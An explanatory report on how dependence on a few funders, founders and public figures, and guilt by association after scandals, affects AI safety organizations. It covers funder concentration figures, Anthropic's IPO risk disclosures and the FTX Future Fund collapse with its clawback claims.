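# Key-Person Dependence and Reputational Contagion in AI Safety Organizations

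## Key-person dependence and reputational contagion defined

AI safety is research, policy work and advocacy aimed at preventing serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including the possibility that people lose control of the systems they build. The field is small, and much of it depends on a few funders, founders, company research teams and public advocates, which creates two risks. Key-person dependence is how much of its money, knowledge, access or authority an organization would lose if one particular person left. Reputational contagion is the loss of trust or support that people or organizations suffer because of someone else's misconduct or bad reputation.

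Corporate boards have long worried about key-person dependence, usually called key-person risk. MacLellan (2023), in *Tesla, JPMorgan, Meta*, describes it as relying too heavily on one individual to keep a company running. That individual need not be the chief executive. A management professor told MacLellan about serving on the board of a restaurant company that depended on its real estate expert.

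Most research on reputational contagion, which management scholars also call guilt by association, comes from studies of companies. Paruchuri and Misangyi (2015) build on earlier work by Jonsson, Greve and Fujiwara-Greve, who found that after a series of scandals at one firm, partners also withdrew more often from similar firms that had no part in them. *How Inductive and Deductive Generalization Shape the Guilt-by-Association Phenomenon Among Firms* describes two ways this happens. People may generalize from likeness and distrust a charity because it resembles the guilty one. They may also start from a theory of what caused the misconduct and distrust anyone who shares the supposed cause. Suppose a fraudster belonged to a philanthropic movement. A donor who reasons from likeness may doubt every charity that uses the movement's name, and would be reassured if a charity dropped it. A donor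 who believes the movement's ethics led to the fraud would not be reassured by a change of name, and may also doubt a research laboratory that never used the name, if its founder holds the same ethical views.

A related term is common exposure, the dependence of many organizations on the same person, funder or label, so that one event hits them all at once. Suppose ten nonprofits each have a one-in-ten chance of losing their main funder in a given year. If they have separate funders that fail independently, the chance that all ten lose their funder in the same year is one in ten billion. If they all rely on the same funder, it is one in ten. In both cases each nonprofit faces the same risk, and an average of one per year loses its funder, so an organization can't tell the two cases apart from its own finances alone.

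### Departure, scandal and discrediting

Three kinds of event can set off the harm: a departure, a scandal or an attempt at discrediting.

A departure is any exit, including death. It need not involve wrongdoing or be complete. Researchers at the Bridgespan Group, a consultancy for nonprofits, reported in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that nearly half of nonprofit founders who step down continue to contribute their knowledge and relationships to the organization. Because people who die cannot do this, studies of sudden deaths probably overstate the harm an ordinary, well-managed resignation would cause.

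A scandal is misconduct, proven or alleged, that becomes public. It often leads to a departure, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate in the evidence. When donations fall after a director's disgrace, some donors may be punishing the organization and others may have left because the director did. Not every scandal does damage. Reuber and Fischer observe in *Organizations Behaving Badly* that outsiders often overlook discreditable acts, even unethical ones. In their model, the likely loss of reputation depends partly on whether people think the organization could have controlled the act, how certain they are that it happened, how threatening they find it and how far they think it departs from normal behavior.

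A discrediting campaign is an organized effort to lower the standing of a person or group, whether or not they did anything wrong. Disbelief gives only partial protection. *Fake news*, from the business school emlyon, reports research in which false stories could change how people saw a company even when they suspected the stories were false.

In reputational contagion, an old scandal can become material for a new campaign against people who had no part in it. AI safety had a clear case in September 2026, when a memo by an outside political adviser to President Trump was circulating in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained the memo for *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*. The adviser portrayed effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with long ties to AI safety, as a cultish fringe and placed Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, among the people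 who built its network. By Curi and Caputo's account, the case against Amodei rested on associations and ideas, with no allegation of wrongdoing. The adviser also brought up Sam Bankman-Fried, the movement's most notorious donor, without linking his crimes to the memo's other complaints.

Ordinary criticism differs from an organized campaign. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) attacks the same movement from the opposite side, as too close to AI companies and too open to handing the future to AI. The essay may well drive away supporters, but it is one writer's published argument.

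### The channels of harm

Whatever the trigger, harm reaches an organization through particular channels, and five cover most cases.

Key-person dependence is plainest in funding. A funder may give because they trust one person, and may stop when that person leaves. All About Estates' *Founders*, an account of founder-led charities, notes that donors sometimes make gifts conditional on the founder staying in charge.

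Unwritten knowledge is what a person knows that no document or colleague could quickly replace, such as why a piece of software works or which experiments have already failed. Access to officials is the ability to get a meeting, a hearing or an early look at a draft law, and it often belongs to a person more than to an employer. Legal control is the formal power to make decisions through board votes, shares or the right to appoint successors. Founders sometimes write their own voting power into a charity's bylaws, which weakens the board's oversight. An organization can also use legal control to limit its dependence on founders. For example, Anthropic has the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), an independent trust that elects most of the company's directors.

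Legitimacy is the general belief that an organization is honest, competent and worth listening to. Contagion works mainly through legitimacy, because an organization can lose legitimacy over someone it never employed. It can then lose money and access too.

A hypothetical example shows how one person's importance can vary by channel. Lantern is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, with twelve staff and a yearly budget of $3 million. Its founder, Ruth, raises $2.4 million of that from one foundation whose director trusts her. She also briefs legislators and speaks to the press, but she has not touched the testing software in years. Tomas, the chief engineer, wrote that software and never documented it, and no funder knows him.

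If Tomas resigns, Lantern keeps its funding, but its tests stop working for months. Ruth's resignation would leave the tests running but cause trouble when the grant is up for renewal. If Ruth stays and a political group campaigns against her, Lantern keeps its software and, for now, its grant, but legislators' aides stop returning her calls. Lantern depends heavily on Ruth for money and access and hardly at all for knowledge, so there is no single answer to how much it depends on her. The campaign may also lead aides to stop returning calls from a second nonprofit that has never worked with Ruth but is backed by the same foundation, which is an example of reputational contagion.

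### The field of AI safety

*A Genealogy of AI Safety* maps about 115 organizations and shows that the AI safety field was almost empty until 2012 or 2013, then grew rapidly from 2015 to 2017 and again from 2021 to 2024. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field had about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, with about 600 in technical research and 500 in other work such as policy. The same author estimated 400 for 2022. These counts are rough. People who hold several posts are easy to count twice, and the introduction on effective altruism's website mentions a few thousand researchers on one technical problem alone.

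Research nonprofits and university centers do technical and policy research outside AI companies. One well-known example is the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell cofounded. Safety teams at companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also do a great deal of technical work. These teams have access to unreleased models and need no outside donors, but their employer can reassign or dissolve them. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research Notes* (2026), based on several weeks spent mapping the field that spring, found that DeepSeek and Elon Musk's xAI had practically no safety teams.

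AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. Britain and the United States both have one. China's counterpart is a network of existing institutions with no staff of its own and almost no budget, so it would lose little except standing if a key person left.

Advocacy groups lobby lawmakers and try to shift public opinion. Some are now large. Americans for Responsible Innovation, founded by a former member of Congress, has 34 employees and probably spends more than $20 million a year, by the mapping project's estimate.

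A few large funders pay for much of the work outside companies and governments. The best known is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Money also passes from one funder to another before it reaches a project, as *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* points out, so two grants under different names may come from the same source. Funders sometimes take leadership or advisory roles in the groups they support. The mapping project found one funder who appeared in senior positions at four organizations.

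Many of these people and much of the early money came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini and Nolan, 2026) traces the movement to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the most effective charities. Followers look for problems that are large, solvable and neglected, which led many of them to malaria nets and some to AI, where they saw an enormous possible harm and very few people working to prevent it. According to the movement's own introduction, *Effective altruism in depth*, its followers helped start the safety teams at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

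EA and AI safety overlap, but each now includes work outside the other. eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) cites Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, as telling AFP that global health and development have for years received much more of the movement's money than AI. Robinson's organization supports the movement without directing it, and EA has no leader or official spokesperson, so on paper it has almost no key-person dependence. Yet the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022 damaged EA badly, because many people had seen the exchange's founder, Bankman-Fried, as the face of the movement. Bankman-Fried had no legal control over EA but was important to it as a source of money and legitimacy.

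People also cannot shed the label just by rejecting it. Dario Amodei denies being a member, and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, told an interviewer in 2025 that she did not identify with the term. The memo's writer still counted both among the network's builders, in part because of Daniela Amodei's marriage to Holden Karnofsky, a prominent EA advocate who once led a philanthropy that funds AI safety work.

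### Natural experiments and difference-in-differences

These risks are hard to measure. Organizations that lose a leader often do badly afterwards, but leaders also tend to leave organizations that are already in trouble, so a decline after a resignation does not prove that the resignation caused it. Removing leaders at random would be the ideal test, but it is not possible.

Researchers look for natural experiments, which are events outside their control, such as a sudden death, that affect some cases and not similar others. A fatal car crash, for example, has nothing to do with whether the victim's organization was about to decline. The Nobel Prize's *Natural experiments help answer important questions* (2021), a popular account of the work that won that year's economics prize, explains that such events come close to the random assignment in a medical trial, though researchers have less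 control over who ends up in which group.

Researchers often analyze natural experiments with difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group. It uses four averages, one for each group before and after the event. The classic example is Card and Krueger (1994). New Jersey raised its minimum wage in April 1992 and neighboring Pennsylvania did not. *Minimum Wages and Employment* used survey data from 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and eastern Pennsylvania, collected shortly before the raise and again seven to eight months after it, and counted each part-time worker as half a full-time one.

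| Average workers per restaurant | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey (wage rose) | 20.4 | 21.0 | +0.6 |
| Pennsylvania (wage unchanged) | 23.3 | 21.2 | −2.1 |

New Jersey's restaurants grew by an average of 0.6 workers, while Pennsylvania's shrank by 2.1 over the same months, probably because the regional economy was weakening. If New Jersey had followed the same path, its average would have fallen to about 18.3 instead of reaching 21.0. The estimated effect of the wage rise is therefore 0.6 − (−2.1) = 2.7 workers per restaurant, or 2.76 in the published figure, which uses unrounded averages. The "after" column alone would suggest no effect, since the two states look alike there, and the New Jersey row alone would suggest only a tiny gain.

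Subtracting twice removes any fixed difference between the groups and any change that affected both equally. *Two-stage differences in differences* (2022) sets this out formally. The method then depends on the parallel trends assumption, which is that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the event. Researchers can't observe this directly, but they can look for evidence against it. Card and Krueger checked New Jersey restaurants that already paid $5 an hour or more, which the new law should hardly have affected. Employment there fell by 2.16 workers, close to the drop in Pennsylvania.

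Reputational contagion is a particular problem for difference-in-differences because the similar organizations that make the best comparison group are also the most likely to be harmed by the scandal. If donations to a charity fall from 100 to 70 after a scandal, and donations to a similar, innocent charity fall from 100 to 90 because donors now distrust both, the method estimates a loss of 20. This understates the first charity's loss of 30 and omits the second charity's loss of 10. A less similar comparison group avoids the problem but makes the parallel trends assumption less plausible.

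Evidence from AI safety comes first below because it concerns the organizations in question, but most of it falls well short of these standards. The field has had only a few major shocks, and much else was changing at the same time. The estimated workforce nearly tripled between 2022 and 2025, a period that includes the fall of FTX, so a simple before-and-after comparison would suggest that the collapse helped the field. There is no control group to show how fast the field would have grown otherwise. Surveys help, but they record what people say about their trust, not what they go on to fund or join.

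Science, business, charities and churches offer many more deaths and scandals to study than AI safety does, often with a usable comparison group. Social movements add long histories, and experiments can assign bad news at random. But this evidence is less direct, because a biology laboratory or a parish differs from a policy nonprofit in Washington. Identifying the channel each study covers helps in deciding which findings carry over. Studies of scientists' deaths mainly show the effects of losing unwritten knowledge, and donation records after charity scandals mainly show the effects on money and legitimacy. Neither is much help in understanding an advocacy group whose one irreplaceable asset is its founder's access to legislators.

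## How concentrated money, authority and public attention are in AI safety

Money is the easiest to measure of the channels through which harm reaches an organization. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists thirteen philanthropic funders, with estimates of what each gave to AI safety in 2025 and what each was likely to give in 2026, as of November 1 of that year.

| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | 2026, expected ($ million) |
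|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Five smaller funders | 17 | 53 |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 |

Coefficient Giving accounts for 72% of the 2025 total and 54% of the expected total for 2026.

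The 2025 share changes little under other ways of counting. Coefficient Giving's $409 million includes $85 million from its fund for global catastrophic risks, some of which may not have gone to AI. Excluding the $85 million lowers the share to 67%. Other errors understate the share. Coefficient Giving's public database omits some grants, and SFF's $35 million includes work outside AI, which received about 14% of that year's round according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. A range of two thirds to three quarters seems fair.

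The 2026 share is much less certain, because most of the figures are plans. Coefficient Giving's $1 billion is for catastrophic risks generally. Its published grants for the year, plus three large ones missing from its database, came to about $527 million by the autumn. If it stopped there and every other funder met its plans, its share would be 38%. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is also an estimate, since the foundation has not published a list of its AI grants. Without that money, Coefficient Giving's share would be 62% if it gave the full $1 billion. Longview's figure comes from hiring materials that it has since taken down. In the summer of 2026, *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* still listed Longview at $350 million and SFF at $30 million.

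Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) provides a rough check on the totals in the table. It estimates that philanthropists spent $9–15 billion on climate change in 2023, about twenty times what they spent on AI safety in 2024. That implies $450–750 million for AI safety in 2024. The table's 2025 total falls inside this range, but it should probably be higher, since giving was growing (Longview's more than doubled between the two years). The table may therefore omit some donors, which would make Coefficient Giving's true share somewhat smaller. Even so, the funder described itself and its main backer as "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropic money, though it had a reason to stress this because it was appealing to new donors.

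AI safety also has fewer independent sources of money than it has funders. Coefficient Giving's money comes mainly from one couple, Cari Tuna and the Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz, through their foundation Good Ventures. Moskovitz also supplied $29 million of the $63 million that SFF recommended in its main 2026 round, and helped pay for the first round at Lightcone Commons, a new platform through which several donors give together. Adding these gifts to Coefficient Giving's raises its 2026 share by only about two percentage points, but they affect how independent the funders are. SFF previously had one funder, the programmer Jaan Tallinn, so gaining a second made it less dependent on one person. But it also made SFF a less independent source of income for nonprofits that already relied on Coefficient Giving.

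### What losing the largest funder would mean

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of concentration from economics, is a simple way to measure an organization's dependence on its funders. It is the sum of the squares of each funder's share of income, and it ranges from almost 0, for many small donors, to 1, for a single funder. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of funders, each giving the same amount, that would produce the same concentration.

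A nonprofit that gets 60% of its income from one funder, 25% from another and 15% from a third has an index of 0.60² + 0.25² + 0.15² = 0.445. Since 1 ÷ 0.445 is about 2.2, its funding is as concentrated as if it had 2.2 equal funders. The same formula applied to the thirteen funders gives an index of 0.54 for the field in 2025, equivalent to 1.8 equal funders, and 0.33 for 2026, equivalent to 3.0.

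The index does not show how long the nonprofit could keep going after losing a funder. Suppose it spends its whole income every year and has reserves equal to nine months of spending. If the largest funder leaves, the other two still cover 40% of costs, and the reserves can cover the remaining 60% for 9 ÷ 0.6 = 15 months. Cutting the budget by a fifth would stretch this to 22.5 months, because the gap would shrink to 40% of the old budget. If the 25% funder also leaves and the budget is not cut, the gap is 85% and the reserves last less than 11 months. A second exit is more likely when the first funder left over a scandal than when its priorities changed.

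Fifteen months may be long enough to find a new funder if only one organization is looking. Suppose ten such nonprofits share the same three funders, and each spends $2 million a year. The largest funder gives them $12 million a year and the other two give $8 million. If the largest funder drops one nonprofit, the other two could replace the lost $1.2 million a year by giving 15% more. If it leaves the field, the ten nonprofits together lose $12 million a year, and the other two funders would have to give two and a half times as much to replace it. If they could give only 50% more, they could fully replace the lost money for three of the ten. Each nonprofit still has an index of 0.445 and fifteen months of money, but all ten would run out in the same month, and their staff would be looking for new jobs at the same time in a small field.

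AI safety depends somewhat less on Coefficient Giving than it did a year ago. If Coefficient Giving had stopped in 2025, the other listed funders would have had to give 3.6 times as much to keep the total the same. If it stopped in 2026, they would have to give 2.2 times what they plan to give. But the sum they would need to replace has grown from about $400 million to as much as $1 billion.

Some grantees try to limit this exposure. According to Coefficient Giving, many of the strongest want no single source to supply more than a minority of their income, so a dollar from another donor can allow them to accept about one more dollar from Good Ventures. But when an outside donor withdraws a dollar, a group that caps Good Ventures at half its income can lose a dollar from Good Ventures as well.

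A list of supporters can look more varied than it is. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI named Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, SFF, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the industry-backed AI Safety Fund among its principal supporters. Coefficient Giving has also funded the Georgetown center. The AI Safety Fund has announced no new grants in 2026 and appears to be winding down. How much protection FAR.AI gets from having several supporters depends on how much each one gives.

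No public dataset appears to cover such amounts for AI safety nonprofits, or how many months of reserves they hold. American charities' public tax returns show income and assets but usually omit donors' names. The shares above therefore describe the field as a whole, and a particular organization may get all of its income from Coefficient Giving or none.

### Newer donors

Some new funders clearly add independent money. In September 2026, Jan Beckers, a German technology investor, committed €50 million over three to seven years. The Astralis Foundation, based in Britain with a sister foundation in Sweden, pools gifts from more than a dozen donors, none of them dominant, and hoped to mobilize about $100 million this year. Beckers's fund and Astralis together make up about 6% of the expected 2026 total.

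A larger part of the new money is tied to AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation, which could become the second-largest funder this year, owns a large stake in OpenAI. The chipmaker Nvidia committed $250 million worth of computing over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents.

Anthropic's staff could become an even bigger source of funding. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most of the company's early employees came from the AI safety community and many from effective altruism. Many of them therefore have a motive to fund this work, and those who hold shares now have the means. The amount they have given or promised is probably the most important missing figure in the field's finances. The bulletin has no row for them, and it would count gifts they make through an adviser such as Longview under the adviser's name.

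Having many employee donors would not make them independent of each other, because their gifts would all depend on Anthropic's share price. Suppose a hundred employees each promise shares worth $5 million at the closing price on the company's first day of trading, November 19. They would score 0.01 on the concentration index, far below the field's 0.33. But Anthropic's market value fell from about $1.76 trillion at that close to nearer $1 trillion nine days later. At $1 trillion, the promised shares would be worth about $285 million instead of $500 million. Every recipient's promised funding would fall by more than 40% at once, without any donor changing their mind.

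Reputational contagion could add to this exposure. An attack on Anthropic for its safety views might lower its share price, reducing what its employees can give, and also damage the reputation of the groups they support. A philanthropist whose fortune came from elsewhere would not be exposed in the same way.

Company money may also be hard for some groups to accept. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. In October 2026, Coefficient Giving announced that it would by default donate its equity in AI companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it would have no financial interest in those companies when making policy grants. Groups that want to criticize Anthropic, or to press for laws that would bind it, have the same reason to be careful about taking company money.

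The newer donors make the field less dependent on Coefficient Giving and more dependent on the fortunes of OpenAI and Anthropic. On balance this is probably an improvement, because losing Coefficient Giving and a decline at the two companies need not happen together.

### Who decides and who speaks

Few people decide where AI safety money goes. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which may give away $40 million this year, has about one full-time worker. Its founder, JueYan Zhang, also advises the trustworthy AI program at Schmidt Sciences, another funder. Lowe Lundin, the only full-time employee of the Transformative AI Fund, is also one of fifteen evaluators at Lightcone Commons. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) consults nine outside organizations about disputed grants and has named four of them, including FAR.AI, which it also funds. These organizations only advise, so FAR.AI's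 dual role matters less than it would on a board.

Schmidt Sciences may be an example of a funder slowed by one departure. Michael Belinsky, who led its AI safety program, left for the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026. On November 1, its website still listed no successor. Schmidt Sciences had also announced no awards from its three AI safety funding calls that year, though decisions on two had been due in the summer. The delay may have had nothing to do with Belinsky's exit. Lightcone Commons also missed its target date for results, without any such departure.

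Small groups can also act fast. SFF published its recommendations on September 30, 2026, and withdrew one three days later because of the recipient's public statements.

Public expertise is concentrated too, although the evidence consists of examples. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the founders of modern AI, chairs the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment backed by about thirty governments. He, Stuart Russell and Dario Amodei were the three witnesses at a US Senate subcommittee hearing on AI regulation in July 2023. In its 2025 appeal to donors, Coefficient Giving supported its case for Epoch AI, a research group it funds, with praise from Bengio and a citation in the 2025 edition of the report. These two endorsements partly overlap, because Bengio chaired the report, though many other experts wrote it. A successful campaign to discredit Bengio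 could therefore weaken an official assessment, past testimony to lawmakers and the standing of groups he has praised.

Nobody seems to have counted how many of the people who chair major reports or serve as their lead authors also testify at legislative hearings and are quoted by journalists as experts. Without that count, it is easy to exaggerate the overlap, because the examples that come to mind involve the most famous people.

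Media attention can settle on someone who does not speak for the field. eNCA reported that the head of Giving What We Can told AFP that effective altruism's lack of a leader was a good thing, even if "sometimes the story doesn't get told." When a movement has no leader, its opponents can choose its representative. In September 2026, according to Curi and Caputo, Trump's allies were casting Amodei as the face of AI "doomerism." A month later, *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) described AI company leaders in general as an increasingly serious political liability.

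Many safety researchers would reject Amodei as their representative. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who cofounded the standards group Guidelight, told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community." Some prominent figures broke openly with the company before it went public. The split could protect them from an attack on Anthropic if the politicians and donors who matter to them notice it.

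### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic had to describe its own exposure when it prepared to sell shares to the public, because American companies must disclose their main risks to investors in a prospectus. It published its prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), on October 26.

In its IPO filing, Anthropic wrote that its public positions, stated values, policy advocacy and executives' statements had already drawn criticism from influential political figures and might continue to. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the consequences the company foresaw: investigations, selective enforcement of rules, and worse treatment in government contracts or in visa decisions for its staff. Anthropic also said it might face enforcement that similar rivals would not. It did not name President Trump, who had mocked Amodei as a "perfect little angel" in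 September. It expected to keep backing political groups and speaking out on AI policy.

Amodei's personal reputation was prominent enough in the filing that Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, put it in the headline alongside human extinction and a feud with the Pentagon. Anthropic also relies on its staff more broadly, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's close reading of the document, has a section headed "Anthropic Is Nothing Without Its People." Legal control of Anthropic seems to depend less on Amodei than the company's public standing does. The seven cofounders hold their special voting power jointly, and on Mowshowitz's reading the Long-Term Benefit Trust would run the company only once enough of them had left. The widely quoted passages don't estimate how much Anthropic would lose if Amodei resigned or became a political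 outcast.

Risk factors are weak evidence of how likely a harm is. Companies have good reason to list everything that could go wrong, because shareholders may sue over a danger that was left out. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* cites Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies stock market listings, as saying that long lists are common. Anthropic's is still much longer than some. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that its risk section has 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in the filing by Meta, Facebook's parent company. Much of the extra length concerns AI itself, so the word count is a poor measure of how much the company depends on its leaders.

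The passages on politics deserve more weight because they describe events that had already happened. In February 2026 Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In August a district court largely sided with the company, ruling that the government had retaliated against it in violation of the First Amendment. In September a divided appeals panel upheld the label, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Nolan reports that the company expects it could suffer "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, since customers may delay or decide against purchases, or demand extra protections in their contracts.

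## Case histories: the FTX collapse and the closure of the Future of Humanity Institute

Between November 2022 and April 2024, AI safety lost one of its largest funders and one of its oldest research institutes. Accounts of each loss usually center on one man. Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, paid for the Future Fund, which ended within days of the exchange's collapse. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded and ran the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford, which closed fifteen months after a racist email from his student days came to light. Bankman-Fried's crimes did lead to the end of the Future Fund, but FHI's closure probably had more to do with a dispute that began years before the email surfaced.

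### What the Future Fund had given

FTX's charitable foundation launched the Future Fund in February 2022 and planned to give away between $100 million and $1 billion that year, according to The Block's *FTX Foundation's Future Fund team resigns, condemns exchange's behavior*. By the middle of the year it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. The staff chose only 25 of these themselves, but those were worth $73 million. Another 69, worth $27 million, were selected from more than 1,700 applications to a three-week open call. The other 168, worth $31 million, came through more than a hundred "regrantors," outsiders who each had between $100,000 and a few million dollars to spend on projects they knew about. Although many people decided where the money went, all of it came from FTX.

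Work on AI received 76 of the grants and $20 million, about 15% of the money. Another $34 million went to building up effective altruism, a source of many of the field's recruits. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates that the Future Fund had given $32 million to AI safety by August, a pace of more than $60 million a year. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), probably the largest funder, gave about $46 million to AI safety in 2023. The Future Fund might have overtaken it, although a new fund's first months may not be typical.

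### November 2022

The FTX Future Fund's team resigned on November 10, 2022 (Fortune, 2022), and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. In *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they could no longer process grants and had "fundamental questions" about the legitimacy of the business that funded them. They expected the fund to break many promises to grantees. Will MacAskill, one of effective altruism's founders, also signed the statement. Bankman-Fried is serving a 25-year prison term for the fraud (Fortune, 2024).

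There seems to be no public total for grants that were promised but never paid. The loss of money that groups expected but had not been promised may have mattered more. The fund had set aside over $100 million for regrantors to spend by the end of September 2022, and they had used less than a third of it by June. Some groups without a grant had also made plans based on FTX's ambitions. Lightcone Infrastructure, a Berkeley nonprofit that runs the online forum LessWrong, never received FTX money for the conference campus it was building, but it says FTX had encouraged it to expand aggressively.

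Open Philanthropy had no money in FTX, but it now had many more applicants. In *Some comments on recent FTX-related events*, it announced that it was pausing most new commitments in AI risk, biosecurity and the growth of effective altruism. It kept its existing promises and continued to make some urgent grants. The pause lasted about two months, after which Open Philanthropy applied a stricter standard to new grants.

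To set that standard, the staff ranked nearly all the grants Open Philanthropy had made in the previous 18 months, along with some from FTX-linked funders. They then calculated how much they could spend each year if the money had to last 20 to 50 years, and set the cutoff to fit that budget. Open Philanthropy's *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* reports that, measured in dollars, about 40% of its own past grants in these areas would have passed outright and about 70% would have passed under certain conditions, with a best single guess of 55%. By that estimate, nearly half of its recent funding would have fallen below the cutoff, including grants to groups that had never dealt with FTX.

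FTX was only one reason for the change. *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* (Berger, 2023) reported that Open Philanthropy's available assets lost almost half their value during 2022, mainly because the stock market fell. The number of good applicants was also growing. Open Philanthropy did not publish how much each factor contributed.

Open Philanthropy offered some relief to Future Fund grantees. It invited applications from those whose money had never arrived and from those who had received it but wanted to return it to FTX's creditors. It later gave $753,162 in career transition grants to individuals who had lost their funding, and made separate grants to affected organizations.

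### Claims by the bankruptcy estate

Groups that had already received their money could be asked to return it. American bankruptcy law lets the people winding up a failed company recover money it gave away with intent to defraud its creditors, generally in the two years before the filing. Someone who sold the company goods in good faith can usually keep the payment, but a charity usually lacks this protection because it gives its donor nothing of financial value in return. A 1998 law protects some charitable gifts, but only those from individuals, and not those made with intent to defraud creditors.

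Lawyers for the FTX estate listed more than 1,200 charitable donations and pursued the largest first. A court-appointed examiner reported in 2024 that the estate had collected about $70 million from over 50 nonprofits without suing them. Molly, of Open Philanthropy's legal team, shared this finding with affected charities in *FTX Examiner Report*, adding that many people with grants under $50,000 had also received repayment demands.

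| Recipient | Received from FTX in 2022 | Documented outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Effective Ventures | $26.8 million | Repaid the full amount |
| Center for AI Safety | At least $6.5 million | Estate sought a subpoena; no repayment on public record |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | About $4 million in grants | Repaid about half after a lawsuit |

Effective Ventures was an umbrella organization for much of the movement, including the Centre for Effective Altruism, the careers service 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can. Effective Ventures' *EV updates* puts the combined settlement of its British and American charities at $26,786,503, the full amount they received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The British charity's share was about $4.2 million. The combined settlement presumably makes up more than a third of the examiner's $70 million.

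In October 2023 the FTX estate asked the bankruptcy court for a subpoena of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit in San Francisco, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried's Payment to AI Nonprofit* reports that the estate's managers said the center had rejected their earlier requests. Whatever it eventually paid, the center survived, and *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists it among the outside groups that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) consulted about disputed grants in 2026.

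Lightcone has given the fullest public account of a claim by the FTX estate. Its head, Oliver Habryka, wrote that it had spent almost all of its FTX grants by the time the exchange failed. Lightcone offered the estate about $700,000, most of its reserves, but the estate rejected the offer without a counteroffer and sued. Lightcone ran out of money in early 2023 and stayed in the red until about the third quarter. It returned around half of what it had received and spent another 15% on legal fees, according to its late 2024 fundraising appeal, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*.

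Such a claim can hurt a nonprofit more than losing a grant. Suppose one received $1 million in June 2022 and had spent $800,000 by November. On Lightcone's terms, it would repay $500,000 and pay its lawyers $150,000. After using the remaining $200,000 of the grant, it would still need to raise $450,000, none of which would fund new work.

Few donors want to pay for a settlement, and Open Philanthropy declined to give Lightcone money for one. Lightcone received $1.7 million from Jaan Tallinn, who was SFF's only funder at the time, and from the company that runs SFF's grant rounds. Part of this was an advance on future gifts, so Tallinn would pay only half of whatever SFF later recommended for Lightcone until he had withheld $1.29 million. The cost of the collapse therefore reduced Lightcone's income for years.

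### The money shock and the reputational shock

Lightcone's finances also help distinguish the two shocks, though only roughly. Its three main funders before the collapse were the Future Fund, Open Philanthropy and SFF. Habryka estimated, very roughly, that two thirds of its 2022 funding had since disappeared and another sixth was going towards the settlement, leaving one sixth. Its yearly spending fell from about $8 million to $3 million.

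The loss of the Future Fund was purely financial, and the sixth that went to the settlement was a legal consequence of the same event. Only the loss of Open Philanthropy could count as reputational contagion, and even its link to FTX is weak. Habryka wrote that Good Ventures would no longer accept Open Philanthropy's recommendations to support Lightcone because doing so might harm Dustin Moskovitz's reputation. The stated objection was to community building among "rationalists," people who try to improve how they reason and who gather around LessWrong, rather than to Lightcone's FTX grants. Habryka was appealing for donations at the time, and had reason to stress that funders had left for reasons unrelated to the quality of Lightcone's work.

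Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure* (2023) records $2.96 million in grants over two years, made after the FTX collapse. Of this, $370,000 was an "exit grant" for work that Open Philanthropy was ending support for, but it had not abandoned Lightcone altogether.

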